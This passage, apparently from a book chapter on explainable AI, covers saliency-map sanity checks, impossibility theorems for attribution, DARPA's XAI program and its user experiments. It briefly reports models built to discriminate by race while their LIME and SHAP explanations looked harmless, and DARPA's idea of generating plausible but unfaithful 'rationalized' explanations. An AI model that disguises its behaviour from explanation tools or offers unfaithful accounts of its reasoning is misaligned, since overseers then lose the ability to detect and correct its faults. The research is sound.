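Other methods do not reliably separate these two models either. If the findings can take values between 0 and 1, so that the interacting model computes 10A + 20AB, Integrated Gradients also gives 20 and 10. Plain gradients do separate the models, giving 30 and 20 for the interacting one. A LIME-style fit that weights all four combinations equally gives 20 and 10 for both models, but it fits the additive model exactly and misses each of the interacting model's outputs by 5. This difference does not appear in the scores, which is a good reason to show users the error of the fit as well.

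### Maps that survive random weights

Researchers often judged saliency maps by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test instead. If a map depends on what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map.

In "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps", Adebayo and colleagues took an Inception network trained on photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output, until no learned weights remained. At each stage they compared the new saliency map with the original, using rank correlation and measures of visual similarity. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained smaller networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. These networks did no better than chance on new pictures, so their maps should have differed from those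 of properly trained networks.

Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses the activations of a late layer to mark broad regions of the picture. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values during the backward pass, failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which combines the two methods. Their maps did not change even when every weight was random. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Someone who saw the outline of a bird in such a map might well conclude that the network had recognised the bird by its shape.

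In the Integrated Gradients maps, the bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, but the pattern of positive and negative scores lost all correlation with the original almost immediately. The method multiplies gradients by the picture's values, so the picture remains visible regardless of the gradients. An engineer judging the maps by eye could easily miss that the network had stopped working.

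Adebayo and colleagues offered the tests as a step towards more rigorous evaluation, not as a verdict on existing methods, and later work supports that caution. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the pictures. It trained different models to classify pictures containing more than one object, with different objects determining the label. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the object that determined the label, and so passed. This makes sense because a map has little to highlight except the object when a picture shows only one on a plain background.

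Designers of new methods still run the test. The maps in *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) change significantly as the weights become random. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a complementary check and acknowledges the test's shortcomings. Passing doesn't show that a map is accurate, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what the network does with them.

### What attribution provably cannot tell

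In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether attribution scores can answer questions people use them for. One is whether raising an input slightly would raise or lower the output, as when a rejected applicant wants to know how to get a loan. Another is whether the output responds to an input at all.

Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness means the scores add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output over some baseline cases. Linearity means that if a model only adds up the separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get on its own.

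The difficulty arises even with a single input. Suppose a bank's model uses only income and gives an applicant a 60% chance of approval, while the average applicant's chance is 40%. Completeness requires the score for income to be the full 20-point difference. Whether a slightly higher income would help her depends on the slope of the model's curve at her income, which can't be inferred from that score.

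Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same holds with many inputs. Take any behaviour near the applicant and any score. One can keep the behaviour fixed and bend the model elsewhere, where the baseline cases lie, until the input receives that score. Neural networks are flexible enough to take such shapes. So for anyone who uses the score to decide between "rises" and "falls",

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

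Sensitivity is the worst-case chance of answering "falls" when the output falls, and specificity is the worst-case chance of answering "rises" when it rises. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, a sum of 1, so the scores do not guarantee better results than guessing.

This describes the worst case, and the methods might do better on networks trained on real data. To find out, they trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and changed the inputs directly to obtain the true answers. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets. On the three image datasets, every method performed about as well as guessing. The image result may matter less in practice, because each input was a single pixel and few users would ask about one pixel.

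Researchers do draw the kind of conclusion the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the study's measure of survival. Model builders can also make explanations misleading on purpose. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated by race while their LIME and SHAP explanations looked harmless.

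### Attempts at repair

Some recent work tries to correct SHAP. *The Explanation Game* (2025) reports that SHAP can give the highest score to an irrelevant input and zero to a critical one. It attributes this to the rule for filling in missing inputs, which determines f(S), not to Shapley's formula. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes practical ways of computing "corrected SHAP scores" with a different rule. A better rule could remove such rankings and might distinguish the two risk models above, but it could not distinguish every such pair, because two scores cannot record four independent outputs.

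Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Suppose a hospital records each patient's temperature with two thermometers. One trained network may rely mostly on the first, and another, equally accurate, mostly on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, proves that in such cases no ranking of the inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. It proposes averaging the scores over many trained models. But averaging gives the two thermometers equal scores, so it no longer ranks one above the other, and the scores describe a collection of models when the hospital uses only one.

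*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs fail even on some very simple functions, and that scores for groups of inputs can succeed. The risk models show why groups might help. If the pair had its own score, the interacting model could receive 10 for A, 0 for B and 20 for the pair, while the additive model received 20, 10 and 0. Scoring pairs makes explanations much longer, however, since 20 inputs already form 190 pairs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues for changing how developers train models. It accepts that attribution after training can succeed in principle, but points out that ordinary training optimizes only for prediction and does not ensure that attribution will work.

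### Finding faults and ruling them out

The best argument for attribution is its use in debugging. Ribeiro and his colleagues examined a classifier that sorted internet posts into Christian and atheist groups with 94% accuracy on its test posts. LIME's explanations listed words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheist group. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time. A second version, trained without many of the misleading words, did worse on the original test (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%).

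People choosing by accuracy on the original test would therefore have picked the worse classifier. The researchers recruited people online who were not machine-learning experts, and most of them picked the better one after reading explanations. In another experiment, similar recruits marked words in LIME's explanations for removal. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes in total and produced a classifier that did much better on the web pages.

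They also deliberately trained a bad classifier, using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study had no sound classifier for comparison, so the fall in trust may have come partly from seeing any explanation or from answering the same questions twice. The rise in mentions of snow is better evidence that the explanations helped, because the classifier's actual fault was its reliance on snow.

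In these examples, the scores suggested a fault that people could then check, for instance by deleting "Posting" and running the classifier again. A wrong suggestion would have wasted a few minutes. The impossibility results matter far more to someone who wants to rule a fault out, such as a regulator, because a score near zero for race does not show that the model ignores race.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define their question before choosing a method. For very small changes to an input, plain gradients are reliable. For larger changes, the user can alter the input and rerun the model. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model responds to ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray. If there is a limit on how steeply the output can change, this check would never raise a false alarm and would catch a real response over 90% of the time. But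 the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels being checked, so this works only for someone who already suspects the watermark.

Davies and Khakzar compare attribution to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained people's actions by stimulus and response without considering what went on in their minds. They still see attribution as a complement to research on a network's internal mechanisms, because people in fields such as healthcare need to know why a model produced a particular output. The comparison fits LIME best, since LIME uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Computing a gradient does require the weights, but a saliency map still shows only how the output depends on the input, not the steps in between.

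## What DARPA asked for in its Explainable AI program

DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals, asked for machine learning techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. DARPA proposed to judge explanations by how much they helped the people who read them. It defined an end user as someone who depends on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst whose software has picked out some activity for further investigation, or a test operator who has to decide how to use a new autonomous system on future missions.

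David Gunning managed the program, and David Aha led its evaluation at the Naval Research Laboratory. Their paper *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) defines explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a user, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. A rule trace or a saliency map concerns one decision. To meet the rest of the definition, an explanation has to improve the user's mental model of the system, so that she knows what to expect in cases she has not seen.

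By this standard, nobody can tell whether an explanation is good by examining the model alone. Gunning and Aha say an automatic measure would be convenient, but they insist on experiments with people.

The definition does not require an explanation to be faithful. DARPA even suggested in the call that software might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights punctuation when its answer is wrong, would do well by this standard. DARPA's plan to test users' predictions offers some indirect protection against unfaithful explanations, since a user who believes a false account of a system will probably mispredict it sooner or later.

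Gunning and Aha covered the explanations of early AI systems in one sentence. They said this work "fell short of user needs for comprehension", much as Clancey had concluded about MYCIN's traces, and that the systems proved "too brittle against real-world complexities". But brittleness was a fault of the programs, not of their explanations. In its 2016 call, DARPA had criticized only the programs, as too expensive to build and too brittle, and had acknowledged significant work on explaining them. Clancey and the psychologists DARPA funded later wrote an essay on explaining deep networks.

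### Phases, people and money

DARPA published the call on 10 August 2016 and started the program in May 2017. It planned an 18-month phase in which each team would demonstrate its system on problems of its own choosing, followed by a 30-month phase of formal comparisons. It chose eleven teams to build systems. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), worked on the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the government's independent evaluator.

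Each team worked on data analytics, autonomy, or both. In data analytics, a model classifies events in video, images and text. Such models raise many false alarms, so the analyst needs help deciding which findings to pursue. In autonomy, a simulated vehicle or other agent is trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). An operator reviews its behaviour after a mission and decides what to entrust to it next. DARPA wanted explanations of high-level decisions, such as a choice of route, and had little interest in low-level motor control.

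DARPA's May 2017 budget justification lists $11.0 million for the program in fiscal year 2017 and a request for $23.84 million for 2018. It also gives the program's earlier name, Understanding Machine Intelligence. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, his slides for prospective bidders, Gunning (2016) expected 8 to 12 development teams at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each. At that rate, eleven teams would cost $8.8 million to $22 million a year, or about $35 million to $88 million over four years.

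The 2018 request is slightly above the yearly range, but the two documents do not necessarily conflict. DARPA also had to pay for the psychology team and the evaluation, and the budget entry includes work beyond explanation, on commonsense reasoning and robust control. Neither document gives the program's total final cost.

Two parts of the plan changed. The call required the psychologists to deliver a computational model that could predict how effective an explanation would be. This would have let developers discard poor explanations before recruiting anyone to test them. By 2019 the schedule listed a "theoretical model" instead. DARPA had also intended the evaluator to set common problems for all the teams in the second phase. Gunning and Aha describe these as problems selected by both the developers and the evaluator, which gave each team more room to work on its own.

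### Three strategies

DARPA suggested three ways of making learned models explainable, while allowing bidders to propose something else.

Deep explanation means changing a deep network, or the way it learns, so that it represents things people can name or generates explanations itself. Raytheon BBN and three universities took this approach in a system that answered questions about pictures. The team matched individual units in the network with concepts such as wheels and handlebars. If those units were active when the network identified a bicycle, the software could explain that the object was a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars. It could also highlight the relevant parts of the picture, retrieve similar training examples, and give reasons against the answers it had rejected.

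This sentence about the bicycle is easy to understand, but someone still has to check that the "wheel" unit responds to wheels, rather than to something that usually accompanies them, such as a road, and that it affects the answer. Gunning (2017), in the progress update *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, shows an "audit trail" that follows the most strongly activated path to an output. A unit can be strongly active without affecting the output, so confirming such a trail would take an intervention.

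The University of Texas at Dallas worked on tractable probabilistic logic models, a family that includes decision trees, to produce interpretable models. These combine logical rules with probabilities in a form that software can query efficiently. The team used them to recognise activities in cooking videos with written descriptions. Users could inspect the model, correct it and add background knowledge, which few could do with a deep network. But the team also combined these models with neural networks, so even a readable rule about chopping onions depended on a network to identify the onion correctly.

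Model induction means experimenting on an existing model to infer a simpler, approximate one. In its call, DARPA cited as its example the work of Ribeiro and his colleagues, who developed LIME. Charles River Analytics built a system called CAMEL that, unlike LIME, examines the inside of the model. The user names concepts from the subject area, and CAMEL looks for how the network represents them. It then runs experiments in which it includes or removes each concept, builds a causal model of the effects, and turns that into a narrative for the user. The team demonstrated CAMEL on a network that detects pedestrians and on one that plays the Atari game Amidar.

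CAMEL depends on the user naming the right concepts. If a pedestrian detector relied on shadows and the user had not named shadows as a concept, the causal model would have to leave them out or attribute their effect to something else. The strategies also overlap, since Gunning's 2017 update lists Charles River among the teams working on deep explanation too.

Every development team had to build an explanation interface along with its model. DARPA thought breakthroughs would come from combining the two, and it wanted dialogues in which users could ask for more detail. The team at the University of California, Berkeley, for example, distinguished between explanations that arise directly from a model and those chosen with the user's beliefs in mind. The second kind is close to what Wallis and Shortliffe had attempted with their ratings of expertise, although Berkeley's systems had to explain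 neural networks.

These were the eleven development teams and a selection of their test problems, as Gunning and Aha describe them:

| Team | Area | Approach | Test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Both | Extra networks that explain the first; networks built from separate modules | Driving, StarCraft II, questions about images |
| Charles River Analytics | Both | Experiments that infer a causal model | Atari, StarCraft II, pedestrian detection |
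| UCLA | Both | Graphs of the parts and causes in a scene or task | Household robot in virtual reality, driving game, video from several cameras |
| Oregon State | Autonomy | Programs in which trained networks make the choices, with smaller networks to explain them | Real-time strategy games |
| PARC | Autonomy | A model of human cognition between the network and the user | Simulated drone flights |
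| Carnegie Mellon | Autonomy | Explainable reinforcement learning | Atari, simulated driving, service robots |
| SRI International | Analytics | Networks that show the evidence they attend to | Questions about images and films |
| Raytheon BBN | Analytics | Concept labels for individual units | Questions about images and video |
| UT Dallas | Analytics | Probabilistic logic models | Activities in cooking and laboratory videos |
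| Texas A&M | Analytics | Simple models that mimic deep ones | Social media, news, images |
| Rutgers | Analytics | Training examples chosen to teach the user what the model infers | Images, text, film events |

In the call, DARPA asked for test problems general enough to share, so that each project would not have "a unique, tailored problem". Several teams answered questions about images or played StarCraft II, but most of the other problems had little in common. A good result from PARC's drone pilots therefore could not show whether its method was better than the one UT Dallas used for cooking videos.

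### From explanation to trust

The call listed five things to measure, roughly in order of increasing difficulty. They stayed much the same in Gunning and Aha's account:

| Measure | What the evaluator wants to know |
|---|---|
| User satisfaction | Do users rate the explanation as clear and useful? |
| Mental model | Do users understand individual decisions and the system's strengths and weaknesses, and can they predict what it will do? |
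| Task performance | Do users make better decisions with the explanation? |
| Trust | Do users know when to rely on the system and when not to? |
| Correctability | Can users find the system's errors and correct them? |

DARPA treated correctability as "extra credit" because it thought correcting mistakes would be beyond most machine learning techniques of the time. Users of an expert system could at least change a rule. Gunning and Aha's categories for the first experiments omit correctability and add the "goodness" of the explanation, which an evaluator judges against a list of criteria without measuring its effect on users.

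IHMC's psychologists arranged the measures in a causal chain:

explanation → better mental model → better performance → appropriate trust and use.

An explanation changes what the user believes about the system. If her new beliefs are accurate, she can predict when it will fail and so make better decisions with it. She may trust it too much or too little at first, but with experience her trust gradually comes to match its reliability. This requires her to explore how the system behaves, especially in borderline cases and where someone could deliberately fool it.

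The chain helps locate a failure. If users like an explanation but cannot predict the system's behavior any better, it has not improved their mental models, and there is little reason to expect better decisions. If they can predict the behavior but still decide badly, they may lack time, or the task may depend on something the explanation does not cover. A satisfaction survey alone would not detect either problem.

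Performance can also improve without a better mental model. In one of DARPA's illustrations, a system reports that two trucks are loading. If it outlines the trucks in the video, an analyst can check the report faster, but she may learn nothing about when the system is likely to be wrong or whether to rely on it later. The evaluators therefore needed to measure mental models separately from performance.

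More trust in a system is not always better. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases. An analyst who accepts every recommendation is right 80 times. An explanation that helped her recognise and correct half of the system's errors, without making her reject any good advice, would raise that to 90. An explanation that only made her more confident would leave her at 80, although she would report greater trust. An experiment that included only cases where the system was right could not distinguish these explanations.

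### Four experimental conditions

For the first evaluations, the Naval Research Laboratory and IHMC gave the teams a template with four conditions. Users performed a task with the explainable system, which gave them all, some or none of its explanations, or with a standard system that was not explainable, which served as the control. Without the control, a team could have made its model easier to explain by making it much less accurate, and comparing results with and without explanations would not have revealed the loss of accuracy.

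The following figures are invented to show how the comparisons work:

| System | Explanations | Users' correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, non-explainable | None | 78 |
| Explainable | None | 74 |
| Explainable | Partial | 77 |
| Explainable | Full | 81 |

Partial explanations add 3 correct decisions to the explainable system, and full explanations add 7 in total. But without explanations, the explainable system yields 4 fewer correct decisions than the standard one, so the net gain is 3. A team that reported only the improvement from 74 to 81 would have overstated its system's usefulness.

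The template did not include a group that received false explanations, or empty ones like those in Shymanski and colleagues' later pension experiment. Reading any explanation, even a false or empty one, may slow users down and make them think harder about the task. Partial explanations don't fully control for this, because they still contain real information. A difference between 74 and 81 would show that the explanations helped, but not that they helped because they described the system correctly.

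### Does explainability cost accuracy?

DARPA assumed that more explainable models would usually be less accurate. According to its call for proposals, "There is an inherent tension" between the two qualities. The most accurate methods, such as deep learning, were often the least explainable, while the most explainable, such as decision trees, were less accurate. Gunning's slides for bidders included a graph of this trade-off for various kinds of model, but he labelled its explainability axis "notional". Gunning and Aha called the whole graph "notional" and softened the claim to "There seems to be an inherent tension".

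DARPA did not regard this trade-off as a fixed law, since it was paying teams to make models more explainable while keeping them accurate. But the premise still shaped the program's goal of offering developers a range of compromises. In May 2022, *XAI*, a web page from the Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E), still described the goal as a set of design options covering the "performance-versus-explainability trade space".

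The program also included readable models, which DARPA introduced in its call with the proviso "even if their performance is less than optimal". One of its examples was a method for learning short lists of if-then rules, from a 2015 paper that Cynthia Rudin co-wrote. In 2019 Rudin attacked the premise that readable models perform worse in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*.

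She pointed out that DARPA's graph had no units and did not come from data. It was unclear which methods would have to be compared to produce it, and comparing a decision-tree program from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would be unfair. In her experience, simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the inputs are meaningful facts, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests. A readable model can even lead to greater accuracy, because people notice mistakes in the data and correct them before retraining it.

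Her best-known example is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. Some US courts used COMPAS, a proprietary program that could draw on more than 130 facts about a person. Rudin and her colleagues found a list of three rules, using only age, sex and number of previous offences, that was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from one Florida county. A defendant could check by hand whether the rules had been applied correctly, which nobody outside the company could do with COMPAS.

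Rudin also gave a more general reason to expect readable models to exist. On many datasets, a large number of models are almost equally accurate, and the larger this set is, the more likely it is to contain a readable one. This is a good reason to look for one, but the search may fail. Her objection to explaining a black box afterwards is stronger. If a surrogate agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the model's answer in the other 10%, and the user may not know which cases those are. If it agreed in every case, it could replace the original model.

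DARPA's call already contained a partial reply in model induction, which can be applied to almost any machine learning system, including one that its users did not build and cannot replace. Telling an inspector that a company should have built a different model does little to help the inspector assess the existing one. This justifies research on explaining black boxes, but it does not justify building a new black box where a readable model would do.

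The other reply is that Rudin's best evidence comes from tables of meaningful facts, while DARPA's problems involved video, language and agents in complicated games. Rudin and her colleagues had also built a network that recognised birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, and it came close to the accuracy of ordinary networks. A user can see which parts the network matched but not why the network scored them as similar, so it is less readable than a list of three rules.

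More recent evidence supports this division by type of data. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven readable models with seven commonly used machine learning models on twenty tabular datasets. The readable models added up separate curves for the inputs, like the model that rediscovered the asthma pattern. The study found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data.

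For language, the trade-off has been harder to avoid. In *Weight-sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained small language models with most of their weights fixed at zero, which made their internal steps easier to follow. Setting more weights to zero made the models less capable. Larger models eased this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping them understandable as they grew. Work on training language models to be interpretable from the start continued in 2026 with *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

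DARPA's premise was therefore a poor general rule, although it was reasonable for many of the problems its teams chose. Rudin's objection also reveals a gap in the experiments, which used a non-explainable system as the control. A team whose explainable network was as accurate as the control would have shown that the explanations did not reduce accuracy. To show that users needed a network at all, the team would also have had to compare it with the best readable model for the same task.

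## What the DARPA program's experiments found

By the time DARPA's program ended in 2021, its teams had tested their explanations on about 12,700 people. Turek, the program's last manager, reports in his slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, that a researcher guided about 1,900 of them, while the rest worked through a study alone, often online.

According to the slides, users preferred systems that explained their decisions to those that did not. Explanations improved users' performance only if the task was hard enough for help to matter, and they were most useful when the AI was wrong. The effort of interpreting explanations could also make users perform worse. The slides give no figures for these findings, so the evidence has to come from the teams' own experiments.

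### A strategy game with no clear winner

Oregon State University's team wanted people who knew a game, but not AI, to be able to judge when an agent should play it for them. The team built a simple game in which an agent controls a tank surrounded by four quadrants and picks one to attack. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) describes the experiment, in which 124 people, 97 of them gamers, each saw one of four versions of the screen:

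- the game alone, with no explanation
- the game with saliency maps, which show the parts of the screen the agent was responding to
- the game with reward bars, which show how much of each type of reward the agent predicted from each possible attack
- the game with both.

In a two-hour session, participants predicted each of 14 decisions by the agent, then saw what it did and the explanation for it. At the end they described in writing how the agent worked, and the researchers scored these descriptions to measure the participants' mental models.

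Dodge, Anderson and colleagues report in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* that only people who saw both saliency maps and reward bars wrote significantly better descriptions of the agent than people who saw no explanation. Reward bars helped people predict the agent's decisions more than saliency maps did, but every group predicted some decisions well and others badly. There was no evidence that any group improved over the session. Even the people who wrote the best descriptions could not reliably predict what the agent would do.

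The team suspected that the agent was part of the problem. It had learned which attacks succeeded without learning how the game worked, so its decisions may have had no coherent explanation. The team built a new agent for a version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. This agent predicts how the game will develop after each possible move, arranges the predictions in a branching tree, and uses the tree to pick a move. The tree is a complete record of the search, much like MYCIN's history tree, and users could browse it. But learned networks make the predictions and rate each position, and the tree doesn't explain their outputs.

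In a study of 22 students, half saw this tree and half saw explanations of an agent that did not look ahead. The students who saw the tree made 48 remarks about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 from the others. The researchers found this encouraging, but the tree also gave students much more to remark on, and the count doesn't show how many remarks were true.

### Reviewing the agent after each move

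The team saw that these participants were struggling both to understand the agent and to invent a method for doing so. The team adapted an existing method for AI, the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s for its own exercises. At regular points in a game, the user writes down what should happen next, watches what happens, explains why, and says what the agent should change.

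The team then gave two groups of experienced players the same agent and the same explanations, and asked them to find flaws in the agent's reasoning. Only one group followed the review, and its members reported an average of 13.2 problems each, against 6.3 in the other group. The review group also found significantly more of the ten known flaws. A larger share of its reports were correct, so its members were not simply guessing more often. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, suggest that labeling the faults may have helped people see a general pattern behind separate cases.

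This is one of the program's clearest results, but it concerns the effect of the review. Both groups had explanations, so the experiment cannot show how much the explanations contributed. People who followed the review without explanations might also have found many of the flaws.

### An agent with nothing to explain

Charles River Analytics began with the Atari game Amidar, in which the player colours in the lines of a board while avoiding enemies. The team trained an agent that seemed to play cleverly, turning down a side path just before an enemy reached it. They wanted to explain such moves by changing one thing and observing how the agent responded. An explanation might be "it turned west to avoid the enemy, and without the enemy it would have gone straight on".

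In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) report that the explanations of their game-playing agent made no sense, and that after much debugging they began to suspect the agent itself. They tested it by removing enemies, colouring in part of the board beforehand or moving the player. The agent's score fell sharply each time, even when the change should have made the game easier. It had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met. They compare it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so, with no idea what the character would otherwise have done.

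They overstate slightly when they call the agent's actions "fundamentally unexplainable", because "It memorised this move" is an explanation, and it is useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the agent. The agent had no strategy, so any explanation that attributed one to it would have been false. More varied training helped with this problem in other games. After training on 10,000 versions of CoinRun, one learning method succeeded in 90% of new versions, and the method they had used for Amidar succeeded in 80%.

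The team also tested whether people could learn when to trust such agents. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Druce, Harradon and Tittle, 2021) reports an experiment in which 18 people watched three Amidar agents with or without explanations. The explanations showed how far the agent's forecast of its own score was from its actual score, how much the current position differed from anything in its training, and whether the agent would still play well if someone altered the board.

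| Measure | With explanations | Without | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 2.60 | Not significant (p = .058) |
| Acceptance (1 to 5) | 4.02 | 2.67 | Significant (p = .03) |
| Predicting how well the agents would play | Slightly better | | Inconclusive |

The paper's abstract reports a significant increase in both trust and acceptance, but the paper's own test does not support the claim about trust. The acceptance result is also weaker than it looks. Participants rated whether the interface helped them understand how the agent would perform, and the group without explanations predictably gave lower ratings because its interface showed little more than the game.

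Higher trust would not have been a clear success either. These agents failed when the board changed slightly, and someone who understood that might well have trusted them less.

### Planted faults in StarCraft

For its main experiment, the Charles River team moved to a small StarCraft II game in which ten marines defend a base. The player could control all ten or hand five of them to an agent. The team built faults into the agent that made it play badly in about a third of the rounds. One fault made it stop attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the number of marines was odd. A player who knew this could decide when to use the agent, or lure the enemy out of that corner first.

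Participants who had spent 50 to 100 hours playing StarCraft II played alone, then with the agent, and then with the agent after using CAMEL, the team's system for explaining behaviour by cause and effect. Their mental models and scores improved after the explanations, but the team found no evidence of significant improvement before them. Players also became better at choosing when to use the agent, which is close to what DARPA meant by appropriate trust.

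Druce and colleagues leave the full results to a separate publication, and *Brittle AI* doesn't give the number of participants. The order of the rounds is a weakness, because everyone had the most practice by the time they received explanations. A group that kept playing without explanations would have shown how much of the gain came from practice.

The faults were also unusually easy to explain. Each followed a rule that the team had written, so one sentence could explain it correctly. The Amidar agent's fault, by contrast, arose in training and did not follow any short rule. The experiment is good evidence that people can use a true and simple account of when a system fails. It is much weaker evidence about whether anyone can produce such an account for a fault that nobody planted.

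Some participants understood correct explanations but rejected them, saying they "made no sense" because no human player would fail in that way. Others said the agent was "scared of the big enemies", or credited it with elaborate tactics when it was only attacking whatever was nearest. To overcome these beliefs, the team had to walk people through the explanations, have them read each one aloud and show them contrasting examples of good and bad play. Faithful explanations can evidently seem implausible to the people who need them, the reverse of the danger Jacovi and Goldberg described.

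### Teaching radiologists by example

The Rutgers University team treated explanation as teaching. If a network says that an X-ray shows a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the software picks a few training images that should lead a learner to expect that answer. Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, call the method Bayesian Teaching. Its central formula is

P(examples | AI's answer) ∝ P(learner reaches that answer | examples) × P(examples).

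The last term favors certain kinds of examples. Here it required a set of four: a collapsed lung the AI had found, a healthy lung it had cleared, a false alarm and a miss. The software drew 10,000 such sets at random, trained a simulated learner on each set alone, and chose a set that made the learner almost certain of the AI's answer. The learner stood in for the radiologist, although it had the same design as the AI.

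Seven trainee radiologists and one medical student took part. For each of eight X-rays, they made their own diagnosis, studied four examples, and then saw a map of where the AI had detected signs of a collapsed lung. On average, they correctly predicted the AI's answer for six of the eight. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the AI was wrong in half of them, so someone who diagnosed every case correctly and assumed the AI would agree would have predicted only four of its answers correctly.

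The participants learned something about the AI's answers, but it isn't clear that they learned it from the examples. The map showed the AI's calculated probability of a collapsed lung at each pixel, and the AI's answer depended on how many pixels had high values. Someone who saw a large bright patch could therefore have predicted "yes" without using the examples. The experiment had no comparison group that received no explanations.

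In the next part, participants learned the AI's answer and decided whether they would certify the AI for similar images. They certified it in 46 of 64 cases where it was right (72%) and 25 of 64 where it was wrong (39%). Folke and colleagues interpret this as appropriate trust. But participants mostly certified the AI when they agreed with it, which they could have done without any explanation. Adding the four examples to the map made no reliable difference, although examples were the method's main idea. With eight participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

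According to Turek, the radiologists in the study could predict the algorithm's output better than they could predict the condition. Even if that is true, the comparison was uneven, because they had seen the algorithm's map and had no comparable help with the condition.

### Visual explanation without users

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko at Boston University, who worked with the Berkeley team, developed RISE, a saliency method that needs only a model's outputs. Their 2018 paper, *RISE*, acknowledges the program's support. RISE hides random parts of a picture, runs the classifier, and repeats this thousands of times. A pixel's importance is roughly the average score for the class over the runs in which that pixel was visible.

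The RISE paper evaluated the maps by deleting pixels in order of importance and recording how quickly the classifier's score fell. On one standard network, the score averaged over the whole deletion was 0.108 for RISE, 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for GradCAM, where lower is better. The paper argued for leaving people out of such tests, because people judge a map by what they would look at. The deletion test is a sensible way to measure faithfulness, but leaving people out is the opposite of what DARPA had asked for, and the test can't show whether a map helps anyone.

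Guided Zoom, from the same group of researchers, uses explanations to correct the classifier. When a network hesitates between similar classes, the software finds the part of the picture that supports each one and compares it with the parts that supported that class in training. Turek gives these accuracies:

| Pictures | Ordinary network | With Guided Zoom |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% |
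| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% |

For birds, this removes about 15% of the errors, which is a useful gain and a counterexample to the idea that work on explanation must reduce accuracy. Turek also says the method confirms that the classifier uses the correct parts of the image, but that is true only if it did so during training. If every wolf in the training pictures had stood in snow, as in the LIME experiment, snow would match the stored evidence perfectly.

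### Giving names to units

Raytheon BBN's plan to explain a bicycle by its wheels and handlebars depended on knowing what individual units in a network respond to. Bau, Zhou and colleagues had published a way to find out in *Network Dissection* (2017). They collected 63,305 pictures in which people had marked the pixels belonging to 1,197 concepts, such as lamps, legs, stripes and colours. For each unit, the method works as follows:

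1. Run the network on every picture and record where in the picture the unit is active, and how strongly.
2. Keep only the strongest 0.5% of these activations, and mark the regions where they occur.
3. For each concept, divide the area where the marked regions and the concept overlap by the total area that either of them covers, over all pictures.
4. If the best result exceeds 0.04, name the unit after that concept.

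The threshold is low. If a unit's regions and the lamps in the pictures cover equal areas, the unit counts as a lamp detector when only about 8% of its regions' area falls on lamps. That overlap is far more than chance would produce for a small object, but a reader who sees the label "lamp" will probably expect a closer match.

The researchers also mixed the units in a layer of a real network, much as P and Q mixed "or" and "and" in the laboratory network. The mixed layer held the same information, but they found 80% fewer distinct concepts among its units. The original units therefore matched human concepts much better than an arbitrary mixture did, although nothing in the training required them to.

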